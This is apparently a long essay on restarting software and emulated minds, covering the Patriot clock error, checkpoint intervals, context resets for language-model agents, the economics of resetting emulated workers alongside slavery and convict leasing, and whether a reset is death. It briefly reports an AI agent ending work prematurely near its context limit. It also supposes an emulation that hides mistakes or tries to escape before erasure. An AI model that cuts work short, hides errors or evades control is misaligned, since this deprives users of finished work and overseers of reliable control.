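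Newer software still ages. For *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026) had AI tools write four web services in three programming languages each, and ran all twelve versions for 48 hours. Every version had passed its functional tests, but memory use rose steadily in eleven of them. Human-written programs showed similar trends. The fastest growth was only 4.4 megabytes an hour, which would fill the test machine's memory in about five months. Santos and colleagues measured the whole machine's memory use, so some of the growth may have come from other programs.

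### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to a clock error that grew for as long as the battery's computer stayed on.

According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the Patriot's computer counted the time since it was switched on in tenths of a second, then converted the count. One tenth can't be written exactly in binary, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits, so the converted time fell behind by just under a ten-millionth of a second for each tenth counted. The system used this time to predict where a Scud would appear next, and its radar processed signals only from a limited area around that point.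 As the error grew, this area moved away from the missile.

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the missile lay outside the search area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. A restart every eight hours would have kept the shift to 55 metres and taken less than five minutes a day. A daily restart would not have been enough, because the shift would have reached about 165 metres after 24 hours.

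The Army had the information to work out how long a Patriot could safely run. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the system's search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, and the system loses its target at 50%, so the limit is about 20 hours. Army officials did not do this calculation. The Patriot's designers had expected it to run for only a few hours in one place, and the officials assumed that other crews were not running their Patriots for eight hours or more at a time.

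On 21 February the Patriot Project Office warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the search area and told them that a software change was coming, but it did not say how long was too long. A crew whose battery had always run for days would have had no reason to think the warning applied to them. The Army had released the corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack.

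Poor records made the problem harder to see. US commanders did not attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. The Army learned of the shift from Israeli commanders, who did use recorders. An employer of emulations would also need good records and a definite limit, in hours, on how long each emulation runs before it is restarted.

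### Saving work and clearing faults

Saving a program's progress and restarting it to clear accumulated faults solve different problems. In 1974 Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out how often to save a long computation that might crash. If each save takes time *S* and crashes come on average every *F* hours, saving every *T* hours costs a fraction *S*/*T* of the machine's time. A crash on average destroys half an interval's work, which costs a further *T*/(2*F*). The total is smallest when

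*T* = √(2*SF*)

Young's example was an IBM computer that failed about once every 14.72 hours of running and took 15 seconds to save its state. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes. At that interval, saving and redoing lost work together take about 2.4% of the machine's time. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used the rule for fifty years.

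The rule could also apply to the archive copies of an emulation. Suppose the lawyer's hardware crashes once a day on average and she has to stop while the owner saves her. If saving her full state takes 400 seconds, the best interval between saves is about 2.3 hours. If the owner can save only the changes, and this takes 1.5 seconds, the best interval falls to about eight and a half minutes, which is fairly close to the five minutes Hanson expected.

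Young's rule is based on the assumption that crashes come at random. Under that assumption, a program that has run for a week is no more likely to crash in the next hour than one that has just started, so restarting it early would gain nothing. An operator therefore can't use the rule to decide when to restart a program that is still working.

Operators can use both saving and restarting on the same program. Garg, Huang and colleagues, in *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, describe saving as corrective and restarting as preventive, and combine the two to finish long computations sooner. If the operator saves the results just before a planned restart, the restart loses no work.

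This combination works for a program because engineers can save its results without the leaked memory, but nobody knows how to save the lawyer's memories of the day without her tiredness.

### Fresh starts for language-model agents

Developers often restart language-model agents without their memory of earlier work. An agent works by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command, and reading the result. Its working memory is its context, the text that the model receives at each step. When a session gets long, developers can clear the context and begin again with a written handover, much as a firm might reset the lawyer and give her notes. The alternative is compaction, which replaces the older part of the session with a summary.

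Both methods respond to a real decline in accuracy. *Slipstream* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the context got longer, even though it still contained all the relevant information. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which tested older, mostly small models, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long task to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from their first mistake.

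The decline is much smaller in some newer models. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks in separate fresh sessions and in continuous sessions of up to 40 tasks. On average, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did almost as well in the continuous sessions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate fell by 5.9 percentage points. However, GPT-5.4 became less consistent on coding tasks. Its average fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved on all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

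These sessions used compaction, which summarises the history when the context grows too long. When Froger and colleagues instead let the agents keep up to 900,000 tokens (word fragments) of history, coding success fell by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek.

Some of the harm came from files the agents had left for themselves. One agent wrote a script that stopped fetching a user's contacts after 130 records, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Attempts succeeded 77.2% of the time when they relied on scripts with a fixed limit, and 86.7% when they relied on scripts that checked they had fetched everything. The difference may partly reflect which tasks led to which kind of script. Clearing an agent's context would not remove a faulty script from its disk, just as resetting the lawyer would not correct her notes.

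Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several accounts of using fresh starts. Its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares running an agent for a long time to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. To make up for the missing memory, the first agent turns the user's request into files for later agents, including a list of features to build (AI Engineer, 2026).

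In a later post on building complete applications, Anthropic compared fresh starts with compaction. Its Sonnet 4.5 model tended to finish work prematurely as it approached what it took to be its context limit. A fresh start with a handover fixed this better than compaction, which was not enough, but added time, computing and complexity. The engineer next used Opus 4.5, which largely lacked this tendency, and so replaced the fresh starts with one continuous session that used compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the fresh starts had become "dead weight". These are a developer's reports on its own products, not controlled comparisons, but they show that a good restart policy can quickly become outdated.

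Compaction has its own drawbacks. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers put 20 unusual project rules into a long conversation, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of the default three. One round of compaction preserved 91% of the rules on average. An agent may be unable to tell that it has lost a rule, because errors in a summary can't be detected from the summary alone (*Beyond Compaction*, 2026). Timing also matters. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), compacting later in a task made results worse for searches but better for coding.

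The nearest existing equivalent of Hanson's spurs is a sub-agent, which takes on part of a task in a fresh context. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that sub-agents improved Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of web research, by 2.8% over its best runs without them. Unlike a spur, which would start with all the lawyer's memories, a sub-agent starts without the main agent's history.

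Engineers call Sonnet 4.5's tendency to finish early "context anxiety". The name describes only its behaviour, and these results don't show whether an agent feels anything.

### Faults that nobody repairs

Repairs are less valuable when restarting is easy. Andrzejak and Silva's server peaked below 450 requests a second, so fixing its leak could at best have tripled its average throughput for an operator who let it run to 798,000 requests. For an operator who already restarted it on the best schedule, the fix could have raised the average by at most about a fifth.

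Restarts can also keep people from noticing a fault. Grottke and colleagues found that a routine job restarted their web server's worker processes every Sunday as a side effect of archiving its logs. They discovered this only when they investigated sudden drops in memory use. An administrator with the same default settings might never notice a leak that took more than a week to cause trouble. Grottke and colleagues also say that administrators usually deal with unfixed bugs by restarting the server or the whole machine.

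Froger and colleagues found a similar problem in how developers test and train agents. Most tests start each task in a fresh session, so they can't reveal that an agent does badly in long ones. Training usually starts each task fresh too. When Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model inside long sessions, its success rate on coding tasks was 6.0 points lower in a continuous session than in fresh ones. When they trained it on the same data one task at a time, the gap was 21.9 points. Training in long sessions could therefore repair at least part of the weakness, but ordinary training with resets had done little to fix it.

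Other engineers repaired faults that a restart could have controlled. The successor to Andrzejak and Silva's server leaked much less. The Army released its correction for the Patriot five days after receiving the Israeli data, although a 90-second restart would have cleared the error each time. Repairs can also fail. Young remarked that computer failures tend to cluster because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't.

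Replaceable parts can make faults easier to study. Anthropic originally kept all of an agent's session in one container, an isolated software environment. If the container stopped responding, engineers had to repair it, and several different faults looked the same from outside. They often couldn't investigate from inside, because the container might hold a customer's data. Anthropic then moved the session record out of the container, so engineers could replace one that failed without losing the history.

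None of these engineers measured whether faults go unfixed for longer when restarting is easy. The cases suggest that much depends on who has to restart the software and who has to fix it. A web administrator can restart Apache in seconds but would usually have to wait for its programmers to fix a bug, and those programmers may never hear about a problem that a weekly restart keeps small.

### Where the comparison with servers fails

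A web server runs the same way whether or not its operator plans to restart it, but an emulated lawyer who knows that the firm will erase her at six might rush her last clause, hide her mistakes or try to escape. Her output would then depend on the reset schedule as well as her tiredness, so a decline measured on ten-hour runs might not predict how she would work on two-hour runs. The firm might also have to pay for supervision, which would raise the restart cost.

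Another difference is that programmers can find a leak and rewrite the faulty code, so that the program no longer needs frequent restarts. The lawyer's owner can't permanently fix her tiredness, and without restarts would have to pay for her sleep every night.

An engineer can measure the downtime, computing and lost work involved in restarting a server. If the lawyer has experiences and objects to being reset, resetting her may also harm her, and measurements of web servers can't show how much.

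## Do cheap resets remove every reason to look after an instance?

An operator who restarts a web server every night has little reason to fix its memory leak, and an employer who resets an emulated lawyer every four hours may have just as little reason to look after her. An owner who gives a worker a break, a night's sleep or a course of treatment spends money now and earns it back later, because the worker does better work or lasts longer. If the owner is about to erase the instance, they could never recover the cost of most care.

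Spending money to maintain an asset lowers profits when the owner can replace it at no cost, as the economist Garland Brinkley (1999) states in a review of *One Dies, Get Another* (1996), Matthew Mancini's history of prisoners whom Southern states leased out as workers. Some owners would look after a worker anyway, out of kindness. But if wages have fallen close to the cost of hardware, those who spend a lot on it will go out of business.

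### Care during a four-hour run

Whether care pays depends on how much of the run is left. Suppose it uses *c* hours of hardware time and raises the lawyer's output by a fraction *g* from then until her reset. The owner could have spent the same hardware time on ordinary cycles of restarting and working, which produce *A* per hour on average. Care therefore pays only if

*g* × (her output from then until the reset) > *c* × *A*

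In the main example of the run-length calculation, a fresh copy loses five points of output an hour, a restart takes half an hour and the best run is four hours. The average is then 0.80 hours' worth of fresh work per hour of hardware. Suppose the lawyer takes a five-minute break after two hours, then works two more and produces a tenth more in those two hours than she would have without the break. She would otherwise have done 1.7 hours' worth of fresh work in them, so the owner gains 0.17 hours' worth. Five minutes of hardware would otherwise have produced 0.07, so the gain is about two and a half times the output lost to the break.

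The margin is small, though. The same break would be worth taking if it raised her output by 4%, but not if it raised it by 3%, which is roughly the average gain in the studies of short breaks. Breaks also lose value as the reset approaches. One that raises output by 10% stops being worth taking about 49 minutes before the end of the run, and with ten minutes left the same improvement would be worth only one minute of hardware time.

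Eight hours of sleep never yields enough extra work to justify the hardware time. The hardware could have produced 6.4 hours' worth of work in that time, and even if the lawyer woke completely fresh, she would do only 0.2 hours' worth more in her last two hours. The owner could let her work longer after the sleep, but a reset also provides a fresh lawyer and takes half an hour of hardware time instead of eight hours. Sleep would be the better choice only if her memories of the day were worth the difference.

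Treating slow damage during a short run is an even worse investment. Suppose the work is gradually making the lawyer depressed, and her output falls by one percentage point for every week she spends at it. An owner who kept her for a year without treating her would lose about a quarter of her work, so weeks of treatment would be worthwhile. In a four-hour run, the decline is too small to notice, and curing it completely at the two-hour mark would gain the owner about one second of work.

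Some of this missing care would not help the lawyer either. If every copy starts from a healthy snapshot and runs for four hours, none runs long enough to become depressed. But she could still feel distress during those four hours, and her owner may have no financial reason to relieve it.

### Care before the snapshot

By the same arithmetic, care can be worthwhile if it comes before the snapshot, because every copy then starts with the benefit. Suppose the firm gives the lawyer a week off, which takes 168 hours of hardware time, and the rest raises her output by 0.1%. A four-hour run, which produces 3.6 hours' worth of fresh work, would gain 13 seconds' worth, and a million runs would gain 3,600 hours' worth. The hardware could otherwise have produced about 134 hours' worth of work during that week, so the gain exceeds the lost work after roughly 37,000 runs.

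Cheap resets therefore shift employers' care from the instance to the template. This fits Bostrom's expectation that employers would put great effort into their templates and even more into the underlying emulation software, since improving the software would help workers in every occupation. For example, a software change that made emulations tire more slowly would be worth far more than giving any one worker a holiday.

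An employer with a million runs could find out which holidays improve output. If output varies by a fifth from run to run, the firm would need about 630,000 runs from each of two snapshots to detect a difference of 0.1% reliably. A large employer might do that many in a day. A smaller one would neither detect the difference nor benefit much from it. If only forty copies share a snapshot of the lawyer who has read a client's file, a week's rest beforehand would gain the firm less than nine minutes of work in total.

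Caring for the template differs from caring for the copies in two ways. Only the template has the holiday, while a million copies remember it and go straight to work. The firm is also interested in what the copies produce, so it would pay just as much for any other preparation that raised output equally.

That preparation could be cruel. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery*, a 2016 post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggested raising an emulation in an extremely punishing environment, copying it, and then only pretending that it would be punished again. The owner would pay for the punishment once and spread the cost over every copy. A week of intimidation that raised output by 0.1% would be as good an investment as a week of rest that raised it by the same amount.

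### Mistakes, goodwill and reputation

An instance's mistakes can cost its owner money long after the reset. In the earlier example, a serious mistake took twenty hours of fresh work to fix. If a distressed lawyer is more likely to make one, a five-minute break is worth taking if it lowers the chance by about one in 300, even if she works no faster afterwards. If she snaps at a client, he may later take his business elsewhere, and the firm loses his fees even if that copy of her no longer exists.

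Owners also need workers to cooperate, and they can't always force them to. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviews economists' work on how owners treated enslaved people. For simple tasks such as rowing a galley, digging silver or picking cotton, owners often kept full control and threatened pain. For jobs that depended on attention, pleasantness or creativity, they more often left the details to the worker, seldom used pain, and let the worker keep some income, which might eventually buy freedom. Hanson expects most emulations to do complex work, where full control would be inefficient.

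Contract law is that kind of work, because an employer can't easily tell a lawyer who looked hard for a loophole and found none from one who didn't look. But a reset worker may need very little to stay willing. The snapshot can supply her goodwill along with her skills, and the owner only has to avoid destroying it for four hours. Supervision would also be easier, as Hanson expects, because a copy who slacks would stand out against thousands of others who started from the same state.

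Hanson wrote the post in reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, who expects much worse. Caplan (2016) says that a large majority of emulations would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". Hanson answers that neither employers today nor buyers of enslaved people in the past valued docility enough to select for such workers. He reports that buyers in the American South paid more for artisan skills and for guarantees against illness and escape, but he found no price data on docility.

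Hanson's review was quick and contains errors. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, calls some of its statements "simply wrong". For instance, Hanson says about 10% of the population in the American South was enslaved, whereas Jenny Bourne, an economist at Carleton College, puts the share at a third in 1790. That mistake is a reason to treat the review as rough, though it doesn't affect the point about complex jobs.

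Reputation could protect workers who can choose their employers. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson notes that an emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before anyone makes the copy. If the lawyer refuses, the firm loses every run it hoped to start from her. In his book, Hanson expects each clan (all the copies of one person) to negotiate over labour as a unit, so a firm that mistreated one copy might lose thousands of others.

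The clan's bargaining power depends on nobody else being willing to do the work on worse terms. A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion argued that some people would always agree to be copied with almost no assurances about what happened to the copies, because they wouldn't identify with them. One such person would be enough to undercut the clan. Hanson similarly argues that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive emulation could staff a whole slave sector.

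### When the lawyer owns her copies

A lineage that owns its own copies might treat them better than an employer would. Suppose the lawyer works for herself and makes her own spurs to check drafts. She knows what bores or upsets them, and before each copying she has to expect that she may turn out to be the spur. If she dislikes that prospect, she can shorten the job or improve the view from the window.

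Participants in *Superintelligence 18* discussed a legal system in which each lineage would support its own copies and govern itself. One suggested that such a system might be fair even if some lineages became dictatorships, because an enslaved copy would also have seized control given the chance. Another raised the case of someone who arranges before being copied for one copy to suffer while another benefits. The lawyer might decide at breakfast that one copy will spend the day with an abusive client while the other goes to the beach, in which case both copies made the decision but only one suffers for it.

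The lawyer at the beach also doesn't remember the abusive client, so she learns nothing that would make her decide differently tomorrow. Lineages also compete for work, so if rivals spend less on their spurs and charge less for checking drafts, she has to match them or lose the work.

### How to motivate a worker who has no future

Neither a bonus next month nor the threat of dismissal will motivate a copy who will end at noon, so her employer has to find some other reason for her to work well.

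An employer could motivate a temporary copy of a lawyer by rewarding somebody she cares about, such as the continuing lawyer she branched off from. The employer could also rely on the copy's own aims. Shulman compares such a worker to a soldier willing to die for her country, who might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her projects. Another option is to select people who don't need a reward. Bostrom suggests that investors would copy workers who volunteer for subsistence pay, and perhaps even those who would hand any surplus back to their owners. Selecting such workers once would be much cheaper than treating every copy well enough to win her over.

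Retirement, the obvious promise to make, is expensive relative to such short runs. A lawyer retired at a thousandth of human speed uses nearly nine hours of hardware time a year, about twice the 4.5 hours her whole run took, including the restart. Slowing her further would reduce computing, but the owner would still have to pay to store her.

An employer would therefore be tempted to promise retirement and erase her anyway. A maintained worker would learn from a broken promise, but the next copy starts from the same snapshot and believes the same promise. A dishonest employer could repeat it indefinitely unless somebody outside the firm kept a record.

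An employer with no better option could still use fear. It would have to threaten something that can happen before the reset, such as pain. Carrying out the threat would take hardware time, but an employer might seldom need to do so if the threat were credible.

### Would slavery pay if wages were low?

Hanson expects slavery to be possible in an emulation economy but not very profitable. In his blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he quotes the economist Paul Krugman on Russian serfdom, who argues that enslaving a man is pointless unless his wage as a free worker would be well above the cost of his keep. Serfdom had faded away in Europe by 1300, when labour was plentiful and there was little spare land. It grew up in Russia in the sixteenth century, when rich land opened for settlement and scarce workers could otherwise have demanded higher wages.

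Hanson argues that if running an emulation costs $10 a year and the market wage is $100, many people will be tempted to copy emulations against their will into hidden computers. If the wage falls almost to $10, they would profit little from doing so. He concludes that low wages would protect emulations more robustly than searching every object that might contain a computer.

The argument works for an owner who takes only a worker's wages, but an owner who also takes away her rest has another source of profit. Suppose free lawyers insist on working twelve-hour days and sleeping at night. They produce 0.35 hours' worth of fresh work per hardware hour, so even at bare subsistence they have to charge the cost of about 2.9 hardware hours for each hour's worth. An owner who resets an unwilling copy needs only 1.25 hardware hours for the same work, and can sell it at the free lawyers' price, which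 is 2.3 times what it costs to produce.

Low wages remove that profit only if enough free workers accept resets themselves, which would bring the market price of labor down to match. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work willingly. Slavery would then gain an owner little, because free workers would already be going without the same rest. But he also expects wages to settle within about a factor of four of hardware costs, which could still leave an enslaver a profit. If wages were three times hardware costs, an enslaver could keep two-thirds of what a worker earned.

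### Harms that no owner has a financial reason to prevent

None of these reasons applies to harm that leaves a worker's output unchanged. A copy might be lonely, or dread noon, and still draft as well as ever. Human studies suggest that performance doesn't always track feelings. The short breaks that Albulescu and colleagues reviewed improved how people felt more than how they performed. An owner who applied the care rule to that evidence would cancel the breaks, even though the workers would clearly feel worse without them.

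If harm raises output, the owner has a reason to cause it. Bostrom suggests that the most productive state for most jobs might be a sullen or anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes, though he claims only that nobody knows otherwise. Hanson thinks plantation workers under threat of pain plausibly produced more, even though they were worse off.

Resets remove the financial reason to avoid harm that would reduce output only later. An owner could set a pace for four hours that would leave the lawyer ill for the next two days. He would lose those two days of work if he maintained her, but he loses nothing if he resets her. The reset at least prevents the illness, although the four hours were still miserable. If the firm retires its copies instead, they retire exhausted, and the firm has no financial reason to care how they feel.

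A reset also erases a worker's memory of what happened to her. A maintained worker who has had a terrible Monday can complain on Tuesday, compare notes with a colleague or warn a friend against the firm. Tuesday's copy of the lawyer can't do any of this because she doesn't remember Monday. If the firm copies and resets a whole team together, her colleagues don't remember it either. The files record how many clauses she finished, but perhaps nothing about how she felt.

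The forgetting that makes spurs useful for confidential work would also hide abuse, which weakens the incentives that looked most promising. A clan can't punish an employer for treatment it never hears about, and a lawyer who makes her own spurs doesn't remember what their work was like.

### Leased convicts in the American South

The American South before and after the Civil War provides a rough test of the claim that people treat workers worse when they can replace them cheaply. Before 1865, enslavers there owned the people they forced to work, so they lost money when one died. After the war, every former Confederate state except Virginia leased prisoners, most of them Black and many convicted on trivial or invented charges, to private employers. These lessees had to feed, house and guard the prisoners but didn't own them. Joseph E. Brown, a former governor of Georgia, began leasing men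 for his coal mines in 1874, starting with 100 at $11 each. Julian Ehsan writes in *Convict Leasing in the South* that if a leased convict died, the lessee simply rented another.

Leased convicts died at appalling rates. In 1886 P. D. Sims, a Tennessee physician, told a national prison congress that 64 of every thousand prisoners died each year in eleven leased prison systems, compared with 15 of every thousand in 28 prisons that didn't lease. Brinkley, in a passage on Alabama, gives a ratio of about ten to one, and reports that a quarter of all Black leased convicts died in 1873. *The Convict Lease System*, an 1893 essay, cites a report of one camp where 10% died every month, a rate that would have left fewer than three in ten alive after a year.

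The estimates differ because they cover different places and years, and because the worst camps attracted the most attention. Sims's averages are the safest guide to the typical difference, but they don't isolate the effect of leasing. The prisons that leased were in the South, which was poorer and had more disease. Lessees also sent prisoners to work in mines and on railway construction, which would have killed more people than prison workshops under any kind of contract.

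Enslaved people before the war died at a lower rate than the convicts. The 1860 census recorded about 18 deaths a year per thousand. The true rate was higher, because the census missed many deaths. But the census figure includes infants and the old, while most convicts were of working age and should have been less likely to die. According to Bourne, the enslaved population of the South grew from about 1.1 million in 1810 to over 3.9 million in 1860. Nearly all of that growth came from births, because Congress had banned the import of enslaved people in 1808. *Slave Mortality* (2016) notes that enslavers tracked death rates to estimate how profitable their investments would be.

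Ownership alone protected people very little. Hanson says owners elsewhere often worked enslaved people to death, especially when war supplied replacements, interest rates made it unprofitable to raise children, or a distant owner judged a manager by that year's production. In the Caribbean and Brazil, where traders kept bringing new captives, enslaved populations would commonly have shrunk by about 20% a decade without new arrivals. Sugar work and tropical disease explain part of that decline, but the pattern fits the care rule, which says that an owner's care depends on how long the owner expects to benefit and what a replacement costs.

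American slaveholders had a financial stake in enslaved children that lasted decades, but still left terrible gaps in their care. Steckel (1985), in *Dimensions and Determinants of Early Childhood Health and Mortality Among American Slaves*, traced newborns' poor health to the period before birth. Pregnant women did exhausting work during planting, hoeing and harvest, which affected the growth of most babies. Later estimates put infant deaths at about 350 per thousand births. The owners either didn't understand the harm or valued the harvest more.

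### Other explanations for the brutality

Some historians treat racial control as the main explanation, ahead of the cost of replacements. In *Punishment after Slavery*, Adamson (1983) argues that Southern states used leasing to stop freed people from becoming ordinary wage workers. He says the brutality in the camps went far beyond what was needed to keep prisoners working. *Freedom and Convict Leasing in the Postbellum South* reports that fifteen years after the war, Georgia imprisoned Black people at more than twelve times the white rate. Black men were most likely to end up in the lease system in places where they had overcome white efforts to keep them dependent.

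The timing also counts against a purely financial explanation. Adamson finds that leasing was less brutal in the early years, under Republican state governments, than after the Democrats regained power. Yet Arkansas and Mississippi at first paid contractors to take prisoners, while later governments charged large sums for them. If only the price of a replacement had mattered, treatment should have improved as it rose. But new laws against petty theft had greatly increased the supply of prisoners. Mississippi's prison population rose from 272 in 1874 to 1,072 at the end of 1877, so lessees could count on getting more.

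Supervision also mattered. States gave up control of the camps, and inspectors rarely came. The president of Louisiana's penitentiary board said in 1874 that the convicts might be "at the bottom of the Mississippi for all I know". Caplan expects that most people won't see emulations as human and that the law will reflect that view. If he is right, emulations could face the same contempt and lack of inspection, however much a reset costs.

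Prisoners did make ill-treatment expensive. Ehsan describes miners who loaded slate into the coal carts to fool the overseers, and others who pretended to be ill. At Brown's former mines, more than half of about a thousand whippings between 1901 and 1904 were for avoiding work and similar offences. Ehsan reports Mancini's conclusion that states ended leasing only when it became less profitable. Brinkley adds that lessees' bids had by then risen to match the wages of free workers. But the prisoners' lives hardly improved, because the states put them to work on chain gangs instead.

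### Where the comparison fails

An owner of emulations would be in the lessee's position towards each instance and in the enslaver's position towards the template.

| Worker | How long the employer can benefit from care | What a replacement costs | Who remembers the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved person in the South after 1808 | A lifetime, and the lives of any children | The full market price of a person | The person, family and neighbours |
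| Leased convict | The rest of the lease or sentence | A small fee, if the courts supply enough prisoners | The convict and fellow prisoners |
| Reset instance | The rest of the run, about four hours | About half an hour of hardware time | Nobody, unless somebody keeps a record |
| Template | Every run until the snapshot is out of date | Years of training | Every copy made from it |

Lessees had much more reason to care for convicts than an owner would have to care for an instance, since a convict might work for years and produced less when sick. Lessees still neglected convicts, so an owner who expects to benefit from an instance for only four hours might do even less.

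Most of what killed convicts couldn't happen to an emulated lawyer in four hours, though. They died of hunger, disease, injuries and overwork, often over weeks or months. One Georgia prisoner told an inquiry in 1908 that his weight had fallen from 218 pounds to 154 in two months. The lawyer needs no food, can't catch typhoid, and starts every run in whatever condition her owner thought most profitable to save. She also does complex work that depends on goodwill, while lessees mostly wanted unskilled labour that an overseer could measure by the cartload.

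Convicts could also remember and report what had happened to them. In July 1886, 109 men at Brown's mines in Cole City, Georgia, barricaded themselves in their quarters and demanded better food, an end to whipping and the dismissal of a cruel overseer. When a state committee visited that year, the prisoners all complained about the camp's whipping boss, and the committee recommended his removal. If the prisoners had been returned to a saved state every four hours, they could have told the committee only what had happened since the last reset.

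## Is a reset a death or a loss of memory?

Suppose a law firm starts a digital lawyer from a snapshot at eight on Monday, erases her at four that afternoon, and starts another instance from the same snapshot at eight on Tuesday. Two people can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about what happened at four. One says the lawyer lost a day's memories, while the other says somebody died on Monday and a very similar person started work on Tuesday.

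### The party nobody remembers

Hanson expects emulations to see a reset as a loss of memory. In *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book*, Michael Cerullo of the Brain Preservation Foundation asked him whether they might instead keep today's idea of death. Hanson answered with his 1994 comparison to a party that the partygoer later forgets, this time because of a drug rather than drink. He said the partygoer probably wouldn't feel about to die as the evening ended, although that is one way of seeing it.

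The comparison to forgetting a party describes what the lawyer loses better than how she loses it. Someone who wakes up after a party has the same brain that went to it. The firm started Tuesday's lawyer from a file saved before Monday's lawyer began work, so nothing carries over from Monday's lawyer to her. The firm could instead have started the second lawyer at noon on Monday, while the first was still working. If it had then erased the first at four, few people would say that the second had forgotten the first one's day. It is hard to see why the first lawyer should care whether the second starts four hours before she ends or sixteen hours after.

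Someone who agrees with Hanson could reply that we should judge the reset from the start of the day, not the end. When the firm saves the lawyer at eight on Monday, she can expect to work that day and also to be there on Tuesday, whatever happens at four. But the instance who has worked since eight can't count on Tuesday in the same way, because Tuesday's lawyer will continue from the snapshot and not from her.

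Animalism, one of the narrower views of survival, doesn't help much with this case. Animalists hold that a person is a living organism. A University of Southampton page on personal identity explains that they regard a teletransporter as fatal if it destroys a traveller's body and assembles a duplicate elsewhere. But an emulation was never an organism, so animalism gives no obvious reason to count the end of one instance as a death. Anyone who says that a reset kills somebody has to hold that each running instance is a separate person.

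*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some supporters of brain emulation think any branch immediately becomes a distinct person, whose termination would be a death. Others think identity consists mainly of memories, so deleting a branch might be permissible as long as the memories persist. Even the second view doesn't clearly excuse the firm, because the reset preserves nearly all of the lawyer's memories but erases Monday's.

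### Later selves and sibling copies

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that survival matters less than people think, and that what matters is a psychological relation between a person now and a person later. Shulman quotes his definitions. Psychological connectedness consists of direct connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and it comes in degrees. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. At fifty the lawyer may remember almost nothing of being six, but she remembers being thirty, at thirty she remembered being fifteen, and at fifteen she remembered a good deal of being six, so she is still psychologically continuous with her six-year-old self.

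The account works well for a later self. At nine, Monday's lawyer and Tuesday's lawyer are both strongly connected to the lawyer in the snapshot. Shulman calls such later selves "copy-descendants". The two are only "copy-siblings" to each other, because they share decades of memories but neither got them from the other. Tuesday's lawyer remembers nothing Monday's lawyer did, and will carry out Monday's plans only if she finds them in the notes.

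Whether Monday's lawyer and Tuesday's are continuous depends on whether the chain connecting them may run backward in time. If it may, it can go from Monday at four back to the snapshot and then forward to Tuesday, and every link is strong. But a chain like that connects far too much, because it would also join two copies who had spent forty years in different trades and had almost nothing left in common. If the chain may only run forward, the lawyer who exists at four on Monday has no later self.

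In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discussed a similar case, a sleeping pill that erases memories of the last half-hour before sleep. Anyone who makes a decision in that half-hour has to leave themselves a letter to read in the morning, as if writing to another person. The lawyer's handover notes serve the same purpose. People who would happily take the pill have some reason not to worry about resets, unless they care about waking up with the same brain.

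### What philosophers say about easier cases

*What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reports a 2009 survey, run through the research database PhilPapers, that included a question about whether a person survives a teletransporter that uses new matter. Of 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, 931 completed the survey. A larger survey in 2020, with 1,785 respondents, repeated the question and added one about mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain. About a thousand people answered the uploading question.

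| Question and group | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020, comparable departments | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020, all respondents | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading, 2020, all respondents | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The first two rows count people who skipped the question under "other answers", while the last two leave them out. Most of philosophers' apparent swing towards "death" between the surveys comes from including a wider range of departments in 2020.

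Fewer surveyed philosophers think a person would survive uploading than teletransportation, possibly because some doubt that an emulation would have experiences. That doubt is a good reason to refuse a brain scan, but it doesn't help decide whether a reset is death or forgetting for an emulated lawyer who already has experiences.

The questions on teletransportation and uploading both concern a later person who remembers everything up to the moment of destruction. A reset is different because Tuesday's lawyer doesn't remember Monday. A philosopher who answered "survival" could still think that a reset kills, because Monday's instance has no later self. Another might think that uploading kills because it destroys the brain, yet see no harm in replacing one run of the software with another. The surveys mainly show that experts disagree even about simpler cases. McKenzie and colleagues report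 that the "other" answers on teletransportation in 2020 included 7.5% who thought there was no fact of the matter.

McKenzie and colleagues also put the uploading question to 22 people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible future revival. Their work gives them a reason to hope that an emulation would be a genuine revival, and 73% at least leaned towards thinking it would be, while 23% leaned against.

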